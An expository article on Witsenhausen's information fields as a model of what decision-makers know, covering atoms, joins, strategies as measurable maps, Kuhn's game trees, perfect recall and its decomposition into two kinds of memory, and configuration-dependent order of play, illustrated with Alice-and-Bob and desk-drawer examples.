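# Information fields and perfect recall in sequential decisions with several agents and Nature

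## How a sigma-field describes what a decision-maker knows

An information field describes mathematically what a decision-maker can distinguish when acting. It suits situations in which several decisions produce one outcome and the decision-makers have seen different things. They may be two card players, two controllers running one plant, or the same person on Monday and again on Friday. Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist, introduced the idea in 1971. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2022) applied it to game theory in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Product Form*. Game theorists had usually described information with a tree.

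Stochastic control studies how to steer a system that chance disturbs, and game theory studies choices whose results depend on other people's choices. Both need an exact way to write down who knows what, and to define perfect recall, which means that a person knows at each decision everything she knew and did at her earlier ones. With information fields, such statements become inclusions between collections of sets.

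### Fields, atoms and joins

Suppose that one of four cards, numbered 1 to 4, lies face down on a table, and an observer learns only whether its number is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4). An event is a subset of {1, 2, 3, 4}. The observer can tell whether the event {1, 2} has happened, and likewise {3, 4}. She can also answer two questions that need no observation at all: whether the card is one of the four (yes) and whether it is none of them (no). She cannot tell whether the card is odd, which is the event {1, 3}. Her knowledge amounts to four events:

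∅, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 4}.

This collection is a sigma-field. A sigma-field over a set D, or field for short, is a collection of subsets of D that contains D and is closed under complement and countable union. Closure under complement reflects the fact that anyone who can tell whether an event happened can also tell whether it failed to happen. Closure under union reflects the fact that anyone who can tell this for each event on a list can tell whether at least one of them happened. The trivial field {∅, D} describes someone who has seen nothing. The complete field contains every subset of D (sixteen of them for the four cards) and describes someone who has turned the card over.

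The atoms of a finite field are its smallest nonempty events. The observer above has two, {1, 2} and {3, 4}. Atoms never overlap and together they cover the whole set, so they form a partition. Every event in the field is a union of atoms, so a field with k atoms has 2^k events, and a list of the atoms specifies the field. The observer cannot tell apart two points in the same atom.

On infinite sets, the atoms do not always determine the field. Over the interval from 0 to 1, the Borel field (the smallest field that contains all the subintervals) and the complete field both have the single points as their atoms, but the complete field is larger. The definition is therefore stated in terms of events, and partitions are used only in the finite case.

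One field is finer than another if it contains all the other's events. The finer field has smaller atoms and represents more knowledge. Two fields need not be comparable. For example, a second observer who learns only whether the card is odd or even has the atoms {1, 3} and {2, 4}, and neither observer's field contains the other's.

If the two observers compare notes, their combined knowledge is the join of their fields, written with the symbol ∨, which is the smallest field that contains both. Merging the two lists of events gives six events, including {1, 2} and {1, 3}, but the merged list is not a field because it lacks their union {1, 2, 3}. Closing it under complement and union gives the join, which contains all sixteen subsets. The atoms of the join are the nonempty overlaps of the original atoms. For example, low and odd gives {1}, and low and even gives {2}. Each overlap is a single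 card, so together the observers know the card.

A product field describes an outcome with several parts. For example, a coin that shows heads or tails and a switch that is on or off have four possible pairs of states. A cylinder is an event that restricts some parts and leaves the rest free, such as "heads, whatever the switch". The product field, written with ⊗, is the smallest field over the pairs that contains all the cylinders. If both factors are complete, the product has all sixteen events, including "heads exactly when the switch is on", which separate conditions on the coin and the switch could not express. If the coin's factor is complete and the switch's factor is trivial, the product has only two atoms, "heads" and "tails". This field represents the knowledge of someone who has seen the coin but not the switch. Nearly all the information fields below have this form, with a complete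 factor for each thing an agent sees and a trivial factor for each thing he does not.

### Witsenhausen's model

The model's basic unit is the agent, who acts exactly once, so a person who acts at several dates counts as several agents, one per date. *Games in Product Form* (Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier, 2024), a set of lecture slides, uses "individual" for the person to avoid confusion. If one individual acts three times and another twice, the model has five agents. (The slides and the 2022 paper both print a product sign here, which would give six, but they label five agents.) In current work on machine learning, *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures* (2026) likewise counts each of n controllers as a separate agent at each time step.

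Each agent a has a set of actions U_a, with a field 𝒰_a over it. A set together with a field is called a measurable space.

Nature is another measurable space, (Ω, F), which covers everything that no agent decides, such as a coin toss, the weather or a bidder's private tastes. An element ω of Ω is a state of Nature. Teneketzis, in *On Information Structures and Nonsequential Stochastic Control*, treats all of chance as a single decision that Nature makes before any agent acts. This loses no generality, because one can always make the random draws in advance and reveal them later, just as a dealer shuffles the whole pack before the first hand. Probabilities are not needed yet, because an agent's ability to tell outcomes apart does not depend on how likely they are.

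Nature's state and one action for every agent together make a configuration, h = (ω, (u_a)). The set of all configurations is the product space

H = Ω × ∏ U_a,

which Witsenhausen called the hybrid space. It carries the product field ℋ = F ⊗ (⊗ 𝒰_a). A configuration is a full record of one way things might go. It has no time index, and nothing in H says which action came first.

Each agent a then has an information field I_a, a field over H whose events all belong to ℋ. These are the events that the agent can tell apart when he acts. Since they are sets of configurations, they can concern other agents' actions as well as chance. Defining the information fields over H keeps them the same whatever strategies the agents adopt. If they were defined over Ω alone, what one agent learns by watching another would depend on the other's strategy. For example, seeing which way somebody turns reveals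 how the coin landed if he turns left only on heads, but reveals nothing about the coin if he always turns left.

One restriction is close to unavoidable. An agent's field must not tell him his own action, since he has yet to choose it. Formally, the factor of I_a that belongs to U_a must be trivial:

I_a ⊂ F ⊗ {∅, U_a} ⊗ (the product of 𝒰_b over all agents b other than a).

Witsenhausen calls this absence of self-information. Without it, an agent with two actions could adopt the rule "do whichever one I am not doing", which no action would satisfy. Heymann and colleagues derive the restriction from playability, the requirement that strategies and a state of Nature always determine exactly one configuration. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) includes it in the definition of the model. The restriction does not make the model less realistic, because each agent acts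 only once. A person who remembers what she did yesterday is modelled as two agents, with today's agent observing the action of yesterday's.

An engineer would more naturally start with observations. An agent reads an instrument, whose reading y depends on Nature and on other agents' actions, and chooses an action by applying a rule g to y. Teneketzis explains how Witsenhausen did without the instrument. The reading is a function of the configuration, so the agent's action is too, and the reading affects the action only through the events it lets the agent tell apart. A thermometer marked in Celsius and one marked in Fahrenheit give different numbers but the same field, so an agent can do anything with one that he can do with the other.

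### Strategies as measurable maps

A strategy for agent a is a map λ_a from H to U_a that is measurable with respect to I_a. This means that for every set V in 𝒰_a, the configurations at which λ_a selects an action in V form an event in I_a:

λ_a⁻¹(V) ∈ I_a for every V ∈ 𝒰_a.

The map λ_a takes a whole configuration as its argument, including things the agent has never seen, but measurability prevents its value from depending on them. Suppose everything is finite and 𝒰_a is complete. For any action u, the set of configurations at which λ_a selects u must be an event in I_a, and so it is a union of atoms. Each atom therefore lies wholly inside or wholly outside that set. It follows that λ_a selects a single action throughout each atom, so the agent does the same thing at any two configurations he cannot tell apart. Conversely, a map that is constant on each atom has unions of atoms as its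 preimages, and is therefore measurable. So in a finite model, λ_a is measurable with respect to I_a exactly when it depends only on what agent a knows.

An agent with m actions whose field has k atoms chooses one action per atom, so it has m^k strategies. Constant maps are always strategies, because their preimages are only ∅ and H, which every field contains. An agent keeps all its old strategies when its field is made finer.

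### Alice and Bob

Heymann and colleagues illustrate the model with two agents. Alice chooses top (T) or bottom (B), and Bob chooses left (L) or right (R). In the first two arrangements Nature plays no role, so H is a square of four points: (T, L), (T, R), (B, L) and (B, R).

Suppose first that they act simultaneously. Neither knows anything of the other's action, so both fields are trivial:

I_a = I_b = {∅, {T, B}} ⊗ {∅, {L, R}}.

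Each field has one atom, the whole square, so each agent has two strategies, both constant. The rule by which Alice plays T when Bob plays L and plays B when Bob plays R is a map from H to her actions, but it is not a strategy, because the set of configurations at which it selects T, {(T, L), (B, L)}, is not an event in her field.

Now let Alice see what Bob does. Bob's field stays trivial, with the whole square as its atom. Alice's becomes

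I_a = {∅, {T, B}} ⊗ {∅, {L}, {R}, {L, R}},

and has two atoms: {(T, L), (B, L)} and {(T, R), (B, R)}. Each atom still contains both of her own actions, as absence of self-information requires. She now has four strategies: always T, always B, T on L with B on R, and B on L with T on R. The rule that failed in the simultaneous case is one of them. Nobody has specified an order of play, yet the fields leave only one that makes sense. Bob must go first, for otherwise Alice would know an action that he had not yet taken.

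Giving Alice a finer field preserves the equilibria of the simultaneous version and may add new ones. Suppose that T and L form a Nash equilibrium of that version, meaning that neither person gains by departing from it alone. Then "always T" and L form an equilibrium of the version in which Alice can see Bob's action. If Bob departs, he still meets T, and if Alice departs while Bob stays at L, she can reach only (B, L), as before. But Alice can now also threaten Bob with a reply that depends on his action, and such threats may support new equilibria. Dubey and Kaneko (1983), in *Information Patterns and Nash Equilibria in Extensive Games*, proved more generally that if players learn more about one another's moves and no more about chance, the old equilibria survive, usually among a rapidly growing number of new ones. More knowledge enlarges what an agent can do, but it does not necessarily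 leave him better off.

The last arrangement adds a coin, with states of Nature ω⁺ for heads and ω⁻ for tails. The product space now has eight points, the corners of a cube. Both agents see the coin, and Alice also sees Bob's action. Bob's field has two atoms, which are opposite faces of the cube:

- heads: {(ω⁺, T, L), (ω⁺, T, R), (ω⁺, B, L), (ω⁺, B, R)}
- tails: {(ω⁻, T, L), (ω⁻, T, R), (ω⁻, B, L), (ω⁻, B, R)}

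Alice's field has four atoms, each an edge of the cube:

- heads and left: {(ω⁺, T, L), (ω⁺, B, L)}
- heads and right: {(ω⁺, T, R), (ω⁺, B, R)}
- tails and left: {(ω⁻, T, L), (ω⁻, B, L)}
- tails and right: {(ω⁻, T, R), (ω⁻, B, R)}

Bob has 2² = 4 strategies and Alice has 2⁴ = 16. Under a given pair of strategies, the coin determines Bob's action, and the coin and Bob's action together determine Alice's. If Bob plays L on heads and R on tails, and Alice plays T on "heads and left" and B on her other three atoms, the outcome is (ω⁺, T, L) on heads and (ω⁻, B, R) on tails.

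Each of Bob's atoms is the union of two of Alice's, so her field is finer than his. Her field is the join of his field and the field that describes his action, so she knows what he knew and what he did. If Alice and Bob were one person at two dates, that would be perfect recall. Acting second does not guarantee it. If Alice sees Bob's action but does not see the coin, her atoms are "left" and "right", with four points each, and neither her field nor Bob's contains the other, even though Bob still has to act first.

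### The comparison with Kuhn's tree

Harold Kuhn's 1953 paper *Extensive Games and the Problem of Information* set out the description that most game theorists use. A game is a tree, and play follows its branches from the root to a leaf. Every vertex with alternatives is a move, which belongs to one player or to chance. Each player's moves are divided into information sets, and she cannot tell apart two moves in the same set. No play may pass through the same information set twice. A strategy assigns an alternative to each of the player's moves and must assign the same alternative to every move in an information set. This requirement corresponds to measurability in the field model.

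In a game tree, someone has to move first. To draw a simultaneous game between Alice and Bob, one can put Alice at the root and join Bob's two decision nodes into one information set, or put Bob at the root and join Alice's. Both trees represent the same situation. Dubey and Kaneko objected to this artificial ordering and pointed out that it becomes hard to carry out when the players form a continuum. They kept the tree but altered it so that several players can move at one position, which suggests that simultaneous moves alone are a weak reason for abandoning trees.

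More fundamentally, Kuhn's model requires the modeller to specify the order of moves first, as a tree, and then the information, as a partition of the tree's vertices, whereas Witsenhausen's starts with the information fields. An order of play may then follow from these fields, as it did when Alice could see Bob's action. The order may also vary with chance or with earlier choices, or it may not exist.

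With this freedom, a choice of strategies may no longer determine a single play. In a tree, any choice of strategies leads to exactly one play, which anybody can find by following the branches. In the field model, one has to solve the system of equations u_a = λ_a(ω, u) for every agent a, where u lists all the actions. The system may have no solution, one, or several, so playability must be checked. For Alice, Bob and their coin, the tree is just as exact as the fields and probably easier to read. The field model is worth the extra work when no fixed order is available, or when the argument relies on inclusions between fields. A field model cannot always be translated back into a tree. The results of Andersland and Teneketzis, in *Information Structures, Causality, and Nonsequential Stochastic Control I*, suggest necessary and sufficient conditions for a finite game to have a tree form.

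Kuhn and Witsenhausen use the word "agent" differently. Kuhn mentioned agents, one for each information set, as an aid to interpretation, but his definition of perfect recall did not use them. A Kuhn agent corresponds to a single piece of knowledge, such as "the coin shows heads and Bob went left", whereas a Witsenhausen agent has a whole field and a plan for everything he might come to know. The tree for the coin game has chance at the root, two moves for Bob and four for Alice, each in its own information set. The game therefore has six Kuhn agents, while its field model has two agents, Bob and Alice.

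An agent also differs from a player. A player is a set of agents who share one objective, and Heymann and colleagues describe her as the leader of a team. If Alice and Bob are rivals, each is a player with one agent. They could also be two agents of one player, such as a firm with two offices or one person in the morning and in the afternoon. Their fields are the same in either case. To turn Witsenhausen's model into a game, Heymann and colleagues divide the agents among the players and give each player a preference over probability distributions on H. They note that their theorem does not use these preferences. It concerns what players can bring about, regardless of their preferences.

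### From 1953 to 2022

A player may randomise by drawing one complete plan before the game starts or by drawing an action separately each time she moves. Kuhn's paper also proved that in a finite game, a player with perfect recall can achieve by separate draws whatever she can achieve by drawing a plan. Robert Aumann extended the theory in 1964 to games with infinitely many actions, where even defining a random strategy takes some care.

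Witsenhausen's 1971 paper addressed control theorists, who wanted to know how the distribution of information among the parts of a system affects what the system can do. But it also placed the model in the context of game theory, citing von Neumann and Morgenstern, Kuhn, and Aumann. Witsenhausen returned to the model in a 1975 paper on its open problems. The later work by Andersland and Teneketzis also came from control theory. In game theory, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten gave agents a central place in their 1988 book, but they took the agents' sets of choices as the basic objects, whereas Witsenhausen had started from the agents' information.

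Heymann and colleagues combined the two lines of research in 2022. They dropped Witsenhausen's assumption that the number of agents is finite, added players to the model, and proved Kuhn's theorem for information fields with continuous sets of actions. They also proved the converse, that a player has perfect recall if separate draws can always replace drawing a plan.

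## One person deciding over several periods

Suppose one person makes a decision at each of T dates, numbered 0 to T − 1. She is a player with T agents, where agent t has an information field I_t and chooses an action u_t. This description doesn't connect the dates, so the agents could equally be T strangers who share her objective. Her memory enters the model only through inclusions between the agents' fields.

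### The four inclusions

Heymann and colleagues state four conditions for this case. The formulas below omit trivial factors. For example, 𝒰_0 stands for the field over H whose events concern only the action at date 0, and F stands for the field over H whose events concern only Nature.

- Sequentiality: I_t ⊂ F ⊗ 𝒰_0 ⊗ … ⊗ 𝒰_(t−1) for every date t.
- Memory of past information: I_(t−1) ⊂ I_t for every t from 1 on.
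- Memory of past actions: 𝒰_0 ⊗ … ⊗ 𝒰_(t−1) ⊂ I_t for every t from 1 on.
- Perfect recall: I_(t−1) ∨ (𝒰_0 ⊗ … ⊗ 𝒰_(t−1)) ⊂ I_t for every t from 1 on.

In a sequential model, agent t may know about Nature and earlier actions, but nothing about his own action or later ones. At date 0 the condition reduces to I_0 ⊂ F. A sequential model is always playable, because one can solve for the actions in order: ω determines u_0, then ω and u_0 determine u_1, and so on. Sequentiality does not restrict what agents can know about Nature. The state of Nature covers all chance events, including future ones, so next year's weather is an event in F and agent 0 may know it. A modeller who wants chance events to be revealed over time has to give the early agents smaller fields.

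The memory conditions set a minimum on what each agent knows. Memory of past information makes the fields a chain, I_0 ⊂ I_1 ⊂ … ⊂ I_(T−1), so in a finite model each atom of a later field lies inside an atom of every earlier one. According to slides by Heymann and colleagues, Witsenhausen (1975) used "station" for a set of agents whose fields form a chain, and "classical" for a sequential system whose agents form a station. A classical system need not have perfect recall, because the definition does not require memory of past actions.

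Perfect recall is exactly the two memories together. Since I_t is itself a field, it contains the join of two fields whenever it contains both of them. One can also check perfect recall one step at a time. It is enough that

I_(t−1) ∨ 𝒰_(t−1) ⊂ I_t for every t from 1 on.

Heymann and colleagues call the left-hand side the choice field of agent t − 1, because it describes what he knew and what he did. Each field in the chain contains the earlier ones, so the actions from all earlier dates accumulate. This shortcut fails without memory of past information. For example, over three dates, let I_1 = 𝒰_0 and I_2 = 𝒰_1. Agents 1 and 2 then each know the previous action, but agent 2 does not know the action at date 0.

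Memory of past information and absence of self-information together imply sequentiality. Absence of self-information, which playability requires, means that no agent knows anything about his own action. Suppose that agent 0 knows something about u_1. By memory of past information agent 1 knows it too, so he knows something about his own action, which is a contradiction. The same argument works for any two dates. Heymann and colleagues use a more general version to show that in a playable model perfect recall always puts the player's own agents in order, even if the order varies with the configuration. Memory of past actions and absence of self-information do not imply sequentiality. If I_0 = 𝒰_1 and I_1 = 𝒰_0, agent 1 remembers the past action and neither agent knows his own, but each has to wait for the other.

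Game theorists who work with trees have found the same components. Ritzberger's *Recall in extensive form games* (1999) decomposes perfect recall into an ordering of the information sets, remembering what one knew, and remembering what one did. Bonanno's *Memory and perfect recall in extensive games* (2004) characterises it by two independent notions, memory of past knowledge and memory of past actions.

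### Two dates and one coin

A small example shows that neither kind of memory implies the other. On Monday a person sees whether a coin shows heads or tails, then puts her key in the left or right desk drawer. On Friday she opens one of the two drawers. There are eight configurations, one for each combination of coin, Monday's drawer and Friday's drawer. Monday's field is always I_0 = F, and only Friday's field, I_1, varies.

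A plan consists of one strategy for Monday and one for Friday. Each plan produces a rule that gives the pair of drawers for heads and the pair for tails. Since there are four possible pairs for each face of the coin, there are 4 × 4 = 16 conceivable rules.

| Friday's field I_1 | Remembers the coin | Remembers the drawer | Number of plans | Rules she can carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | yes | no | 16 | 16 |
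| 𝒰_0 | no | yes | 16 | 12 |
| trivial | no | no | 8 | 8 |
| F ∨ 𝒰_0 | yes | yes | 64 | 16 |

All four models are sequential, so a fixed order of dates guarantees neither kind of memory.

With I_1 = F, she remembers the coin but not where she put the key. Her choice of drawer on each day can depend on the coin in any way, so she can carry out all 16 rules. But she cannot make Friday's choice depend directly on Monday's. If her plan puts the key on the left after heads and she puts it on the right by mistake, she will choose the same drawer on Friday as if she had put it on the left.

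With I_1 = 𝒰_0, she remembers the drawer but not the coin. She can always go back to the key, even if she did not follow her plan on Monday. If she puts the key on the left after heads and on the right after tails, she can also work out on Friday how the coin fell, but then she can no longer choose the drawer for other reasons. The four rules she cannot carry out are those that put the key in the same drawer whichever way the coin falls, but open different drawers on Friday depending on the coin.

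With a trivial I_1, she remembers neither, so she has to choose Friday's drawer in advance. She can still be sure of finding the key, but only if she always puts it in that drawer.

When I_1 = F ∨ 𝒰_0, she has perfect recall. Friday's field then has four atoms, like Alice's when she saw both the coin and Bob's action, so she has 16 strategies for Friday. Combined with the four strategies for Monday, these give 64 plans.

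### Why memory of past actions can look redundant

Perfect recall gives this person 64 plans, but they produce only 16 different rules, all of which she could already carry out by remembering the coin. Each rule comes from four plans, which differ only in what she would do on Friday if the key were in a drawer other than the one the plan specifies. This never happens while she follows the plan.

The same is true over any number of dates. Suppose that the person has memory of past information and follows a pure plan λ_0, …, λ_(T−1), with one strategy for each agent and no randomisation. Take an earlier date s < t. The map λ_s is measurable with respect to I_s, and I_s ⊂ I_t, so λ_s is measurable with respect to I_t as well. Agent t therefore knows enough to compute the value of λ_s, and if agent s followed the plan, that value is u_s. In terms of events, for any set V in 𝒰_s, the events

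{h : u_s ∈ V} and λ_s⁻¹(V)

contain the same configurations among those in which agent s followed the plan. The event λ_s⁻¹(V) always belongs to I_t, even when {h : u_s ∈ V} does not.

It follows that, in a finite model, remembering her past actions as well gives her no new outcomes. If a plan refers to past actions, we can replace each one, starting from the earliest date, with the rule that produced it. The new plan refers only to remembered information and leads to the same configuration for every state of Nature.

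For example, suppose the manager of a reservoir remembers the initial water level and each week's rainfall, and releases water according to a fixed rule. She can work out the current level without a gauge or a record of her releases, because she can calculate each release from the rule and what she remembers. But if she accidentally releases two units more than the rule prescribes each week, her estimate will be six units too high after three weeks. A record of her actual releases would let her calculate the correct level.

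If a single person maximises an expected payoff, forgetting her actions therefore does not lower the expected payoff she can achieve, provided that she remembers her information and keeps to her plan. She also cannot do better by randomising. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) note in *Simplifying Imperfect Recall Games* that a single player who never meets the same information set twice always has an optimal pure strategy. This helps to explain why control theorists often leave past actions out of the controller's information. In their slides, Heymann and colleagues give two ways to model a controller over time. Agent t has either a field of events about Nature that grows with t, or the same field together with all past actions. Both versions allow the same outcomes for a controller who follows a pure policy.

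All this depends on remembering past information. If the person with the desk has a trivial field on Friday, learning where she put the key raises the number of rules she can carry out from 8 to 12.

### Randomising, slipping and changing one's mind

Reconstructing past actions assumes that the person still knows her plan and that she carried it out, neither of which is part of the fields. The dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* makes the related point that, in trees without perfect recall, a strategy may contain information that the information partition does not describe.

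A person who randomises cannot reconstruct her action from the plan alone. If a burglar knows her habits and has also seen the first coin, then under any pure plan he knows which drawer holds the key. So on Monday she privately tosses a second, fair coin to choose the drawer, and the burglar's first guess is right only half the time. But if she remembers only the first coin on Friday, her own first guess is also right only half the time. Her field F does not include the second toss, so no event in F coincides with "the key is on the left". With I_1 = F ∨ 𝒰_0, which does include it, she opens the correct drawer every time. A single random draw that fixed both days' actions in advance would also keep them matched, and the case of two partners who cannot see each other's moves shows how valuable this can be.

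Slips also prevent a person from inferring her past actions from her plan. *Information Flows and Memory in Games* (Battigalli and Generoso, 2021) describes Alice, who has left home, cannot remember whether she locked the door, and must decide whether to go back and check. Nature plays no role, and both of her fields are trivial. She therefore has memory of past information, since there was none to remember, but no memory of past actions. If she always locked the door and never slipped, she could infer that it was locked. People who go back to check usually know that they meant to lock the door but doubt that they did.

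Forgetting one's own actions is a relatively mild failure. Gimbert and colleagues study a condition called A-loss recall, under which anything the player has forgotten can be traced to one of her own actions, where she remembers where she made the choice but not what she chose. In a finite sequential model, a player who remembers her past information always has A-loss recall. If two histories lead to the same atom of I_t, they also lie in the same atom of every earlier field, so the first difference in the player's own record must be between two actions she took with the same information. For one player with A-loss recall, an optimal strategy can be found in polynomial time, but the corresponding decision problem is NP-complete for players who may also forget other things, even if they never meet the same information set twice.

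A-loss recall also affects whether a person will want to keep to her plan. According to *Minimum memory for equivalence between ex ante optimality and time-consistency*, it is sufficient to ensure that she never has reason to change a plan that was best at the outset. It is also necessary in the sense that, whenever it fails, there are payoffs for which she would have reason to change such a plan.

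*Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall* (Halpern and Pass, 2022) discusses an example of this from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). Nature moves left or right with equal probability, and the person sees the move. She may stop and receive 2, or continue. If she continues, she forgets Nature's move and has to guess it. If Nature moved left, she receives 3 for a correct guess and −6 for a wrong one. If Nature moved right, she receives 4 for a correct guess and −2 for a wrong one. In terms of fields, I_0 = F and I_1 = 𝒰_0, so agent 1 knows that agent 0 continued, but not which move agent 0 saw.

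The best plan is to stop after left, and to continue after right and guess "right". Its expected payoff is (2 + 4)/2 = 3. Because the person continues only after right, she can guess correctly without remembering Nature's move. But if Nature has moved left, she would prefer to continue and guess "left", for 3 instead of 2. If she changed her plan only in this case, agent 1 would have to guess "left" after left and "right" after right, which he cannot tell apart. The combined rule is not measurable with respect to I_1, so it is not a strategy. Halpern and Pass argue that if a person always knows her current plan and may change it, the information sets no longer correctly describe what she knows.

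With perfect recall she would continue in both cases and guess correctly, for an expected payoff of (3 + 4)/2 = 3.5. *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games* finds that, in general, a player's utility gain from perfect recall can be arbitrarily large.

Even a person who never changes her mind has to remember which plan she chose. Halpern and Pass change the payoffs after right to 3 for a correct guess and −6 for a wrong one, so that the two sides are symmetric. One plan is now to continue only after left and guess "left". Another is to continue only after right and guess "right". Each is worth 2.5. If she forgets which plan she is following and guesses at random, the guess is worth −1.5 on average and the whole plan only 0.25. She would do better to stop in both cases and take 2. With perfect recall, she could work out the best action at each date from what she remembers, and she could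 choose any of the best actions if several were equally good.

### Several players with several dates each

When there are N players and player p acts at T^p dates, each agent needs two labels. Agent (p, t) is player p at her own date t, where t runs from 0 to T^p − 1, and the number of agents is the sum T^1 + … + T^N. The memory conditions for player p become

I_(p,t−1) ⊂ I_(p,t) for her past information, and

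𝒰_(p,0) ⊗ … ⊗ 𝒰_(p,t−1) ⊂ I_(p,t) for her past actions.

She has perfect recall if both conditions hold. Other players' actions appear on the left-hand side only through events that she already knew.

Heymann and colleagues then write down a stronger inclusion, which puts the past actions of all players into I_(p,t). They describe it as memory of all players' past actions, but it also requires the player to have observed the other players' actions. Their formula also uses the same range of dates for every player, which assumes a common clock, whereas t otherwise only counts a player's own decisions. Their general definition of perfect recall avoids both problems because it refers only to what the player's own earlier agents knew and did.

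Repeated sealed-bid auctions show the difference. Suppose two bidders compete in two rounds and learn only the winning bid after the first round. One bidder bids 50. If the winning bid is 60, she knows that her rival bid 60. If it is 50, she knows only that her rival bid at most 50. In the second round her field contains her earlier information, her own bid and the announcement, so she has perfect recall in either case. The stronger inclusion fails because she cannot always tell what her rival bid. If perfect recall required that inclusion, she would lack perfect recall because the auctioneer does not reveal losing bids.

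For one player among several, the condition corresponding to sequentiality allows I_(p,t) to depend only on Nature, her own earlier actions and any actions of the other players. This puts her own agents in order but does not ensure that the whole game is playable. For example, if two players have one agent each and each agent sees the other's action, both players satisfy the condition, but the game cannot start because neither agent can act first.

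The argument about redundancy also applies to the player's own actions. If player p remembers her past information and follows a pure plan, she can compute what she did, whatever the others did. She cannot compute a rival's action this way, because she would need to know both the rival's plan and the information the rival acted on.

### Whether memory belongs to the rules

Kuhn took perfect recall to mean that the rules of the game allow each player to remember what she knew and chose. Battigalli and Generoso object that it is unclear how rules could prevent anyone from remembering. Rules can determine what a player is shown, but what she remembers depends on her. They propose a separation principle, under which a formal description of the rules should not depend on the players' personal features. Economists already follow this principle for tastes, since they specify a game's monetary prizes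 first and add the players' attitudes to risk afterwards. Information partitions violate it because they combine what a player is shown with what she remembers.

Their alternative describes information as a flow. Under the rules, a player receives messages at the start and as play proceeds. These messages depend on the actions so far and specify which actions she may take next. Her personal history is the sequence of messages she has received and actions she has taken. Memory is a separate object, a correspondence that assigns to each such sequence the set of sequences consistent with what she retains. With perfect memory, this set contains only the true sequence. An information partition instead describes a stock, the information she has at a given moment, without recording how she got it.

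Chess illustrates the difference. In a game without a written record, each player sees every move but has to remember the earlier ones. On a website that lists the moves, each player can see the whole game so far at every turn. Players with perfect memory have the same information in both cases, but players who remember only the latest message have perfect recall only on the website.

One can express much of this with fields. Let ℳ_t be the field generated by the message at date t. By that date the rules and the person's own actions have supplied her with

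R_t = ℳ_0 ∨ … ∨ ℳ_t ∨ 𝒰_0 ∨ … ∨ 𝒰_(t−1).

The fields R_t always satisfy perfect recall, because R_t contains both R_(t−1) and 𝒰_(t−1). The person retains a field I_t ⊂ R_t, and with perfect memory I_t = R_t. Battigalli and Generoso prove that, in finite games, an information structure has perfect recall exactly when some system of messages, combined with perfect memory, generates it. To construct the messages, they tell the player at each point which information set she is in. In terms of fields, this means ℳ_t = I_t.

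The four cases with the desk are four memories under the same rules. The only informative message is the coin on Monday, so R_1 = F ∨ 𝒰_0. The person with I_1 = F has forgotten her action, the person with I_1 = 𝒰_0 has forgotten the message, the person with the trivial field has forgotten both, and the person with I_1 = F ∨ 𝒰_0 has forgotten nothing. Under other rules, the same fields can arise from different memories. If the coin is still on the desk on Friday, someone who has forgotten everything about Monday also has I_1 = F. A note in the desk that records both the coin and the drawer would give her F ∨ 𝒰_0, and so perfect recall in the formal sense. Battigalli and Generoso give a similar example, in which a player does not know which of two people moved before him, either because nobody told him or because he forgot.

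A modeller can therefore respect the separation principle by specifying R_t for the rules and I_t for the person. Witsenhausen's model includes only I_t, from which the modeller cannot recover R_t. Heymann and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity in their slides, where they interpret the inclusion of one agent's field in another's either as communication between two agents or as one individual not forgetting. The source of the information makes no difference to results that depend only on what each agent can tell apart when he acts, including Kuhn's theorem. It does matter to the designer of an auction or an experiment, who can choose the messages but not the participants' memories.

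Some kinds of memory do not correspond to a field. In a finite model, a field divides the configurations into atoms, so if a person cannot tell x from y and cannot tell y from z, she cannot tell x from z either. But someone who remembers temperatures to within one degree may confuse 20 with 21 and 21 with 22, but never 20 with 22. Battigalli and Generoso call this fuzzy memory and list it among the kinds that yield a partition, but in general it does not. They also consider a person with distorted memory, who rules out what actually happened. A field cannot represent her memory either, because the atom it assigns to a configuration always contains that configuration.

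## When a coin or an earlier choice decides who moves first

The agents of the previous section acted in a fixed order because they represented one person's decisions at successive times. In other situations the order depends on chance, as when a coin decides which of two players starts, or on what somebody does, as when a chairman chooses whom to call on next. Information fields can describe these situations without modification, but the definitions of order and perfect recall have to change. So far they have compared whole fields, and the comparison now has to be made separately for each order of play.

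### The coin decides

The slides by Heymann and colleagues contain a small example, which fits Alice, Bob and their coin. Both see the coin. On heads Alice acts first, and Bob sees what she does. On tails Bob acts first, and Alice sees what he does. The product space is the same cube of eight configurations as before, but the fields differ. Alice's field has three atoms:

- heads: {(ω⁺, T, L), (ω⁺, T, R), (ω⁺, B, L), (ω⁺, B, R)}
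- tails and left: {(ω⁻, T, L), (ω⁻, B, L)}
- tails and right: {(ω⁻, T, R), (ω⁻, B, R)}

Bob's field also has three:

- tails: {(ω⁻, T, L), (ω⁻, T, R), (ω⁻, B, L), (ω⁻, B, R)}
- heads and top: {(ω⁺, T, L), (ω⁺, T, R)}
- heads and bottom: {(ω⁺, B, L), (ω⁺, B, R)}

Each of them therefore has 2³ = 8 strategies. Suppose Alice plays T on heads, and on tails answers L with T and R with B. Suppose Bob plays R on tails, and on heads answers T with L and B with R. On heads Alice plays T and Bob replies L, so the outcome is (ω⁺, T, L). On tails Bob plays R and Alice replies B, so it is (ω⁻, B, R).

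The model is not sequential, because no fixed order of moves fits these fields. If Alice always went first, her field could contain only events about the coin, but it contains "tails and left", which concerns Bob's action. Bob cannot always go first either, because his field contains "heads and top", which concerns Alice's action.

The game still has a game tree, with chance moving at the root. After heads, Alice has one decision node and Bob then has two, one for each of her actions. After tails, Bob has one and Alice then has two. Each of these six nodes is its own information set, three for Alice and three for Bob, and these sets correspond to the atoms above. The order of play in a tree can differ between branches, so sequentiality, which requires the same order everywhere, is too strict to cover all game trees.

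### Configuration-orderings

Witsenhausen's remedy was to let the order depend on the configuration. For finitely many agents, a configuration-ordering is a map φ that assigns to each configuration h a list φ(h) of all the agents, each appearing once, in the order in which they act if h occurs.

The conditions below also use incomplete lists. Let κ be a list of one or more different agents, which may leave some out. (Heymann and colleagues call κ a partial ordering, which here means the beginning of an order.) The configurations compatible with κ are those whose order of play starts with κ:

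H_κ = {h ∈ H : φ(h) begins with κ}.

With two agents, κ can be (a), (b), (a, b) or (b, a). With three agents, there are fifteen possibilities: three lists of one agent, six of two and six of three.

For the coin example, the natural choice is

φ(h) = (a, b) if h has heads, and φ(h) = (b, a) if h has tails.

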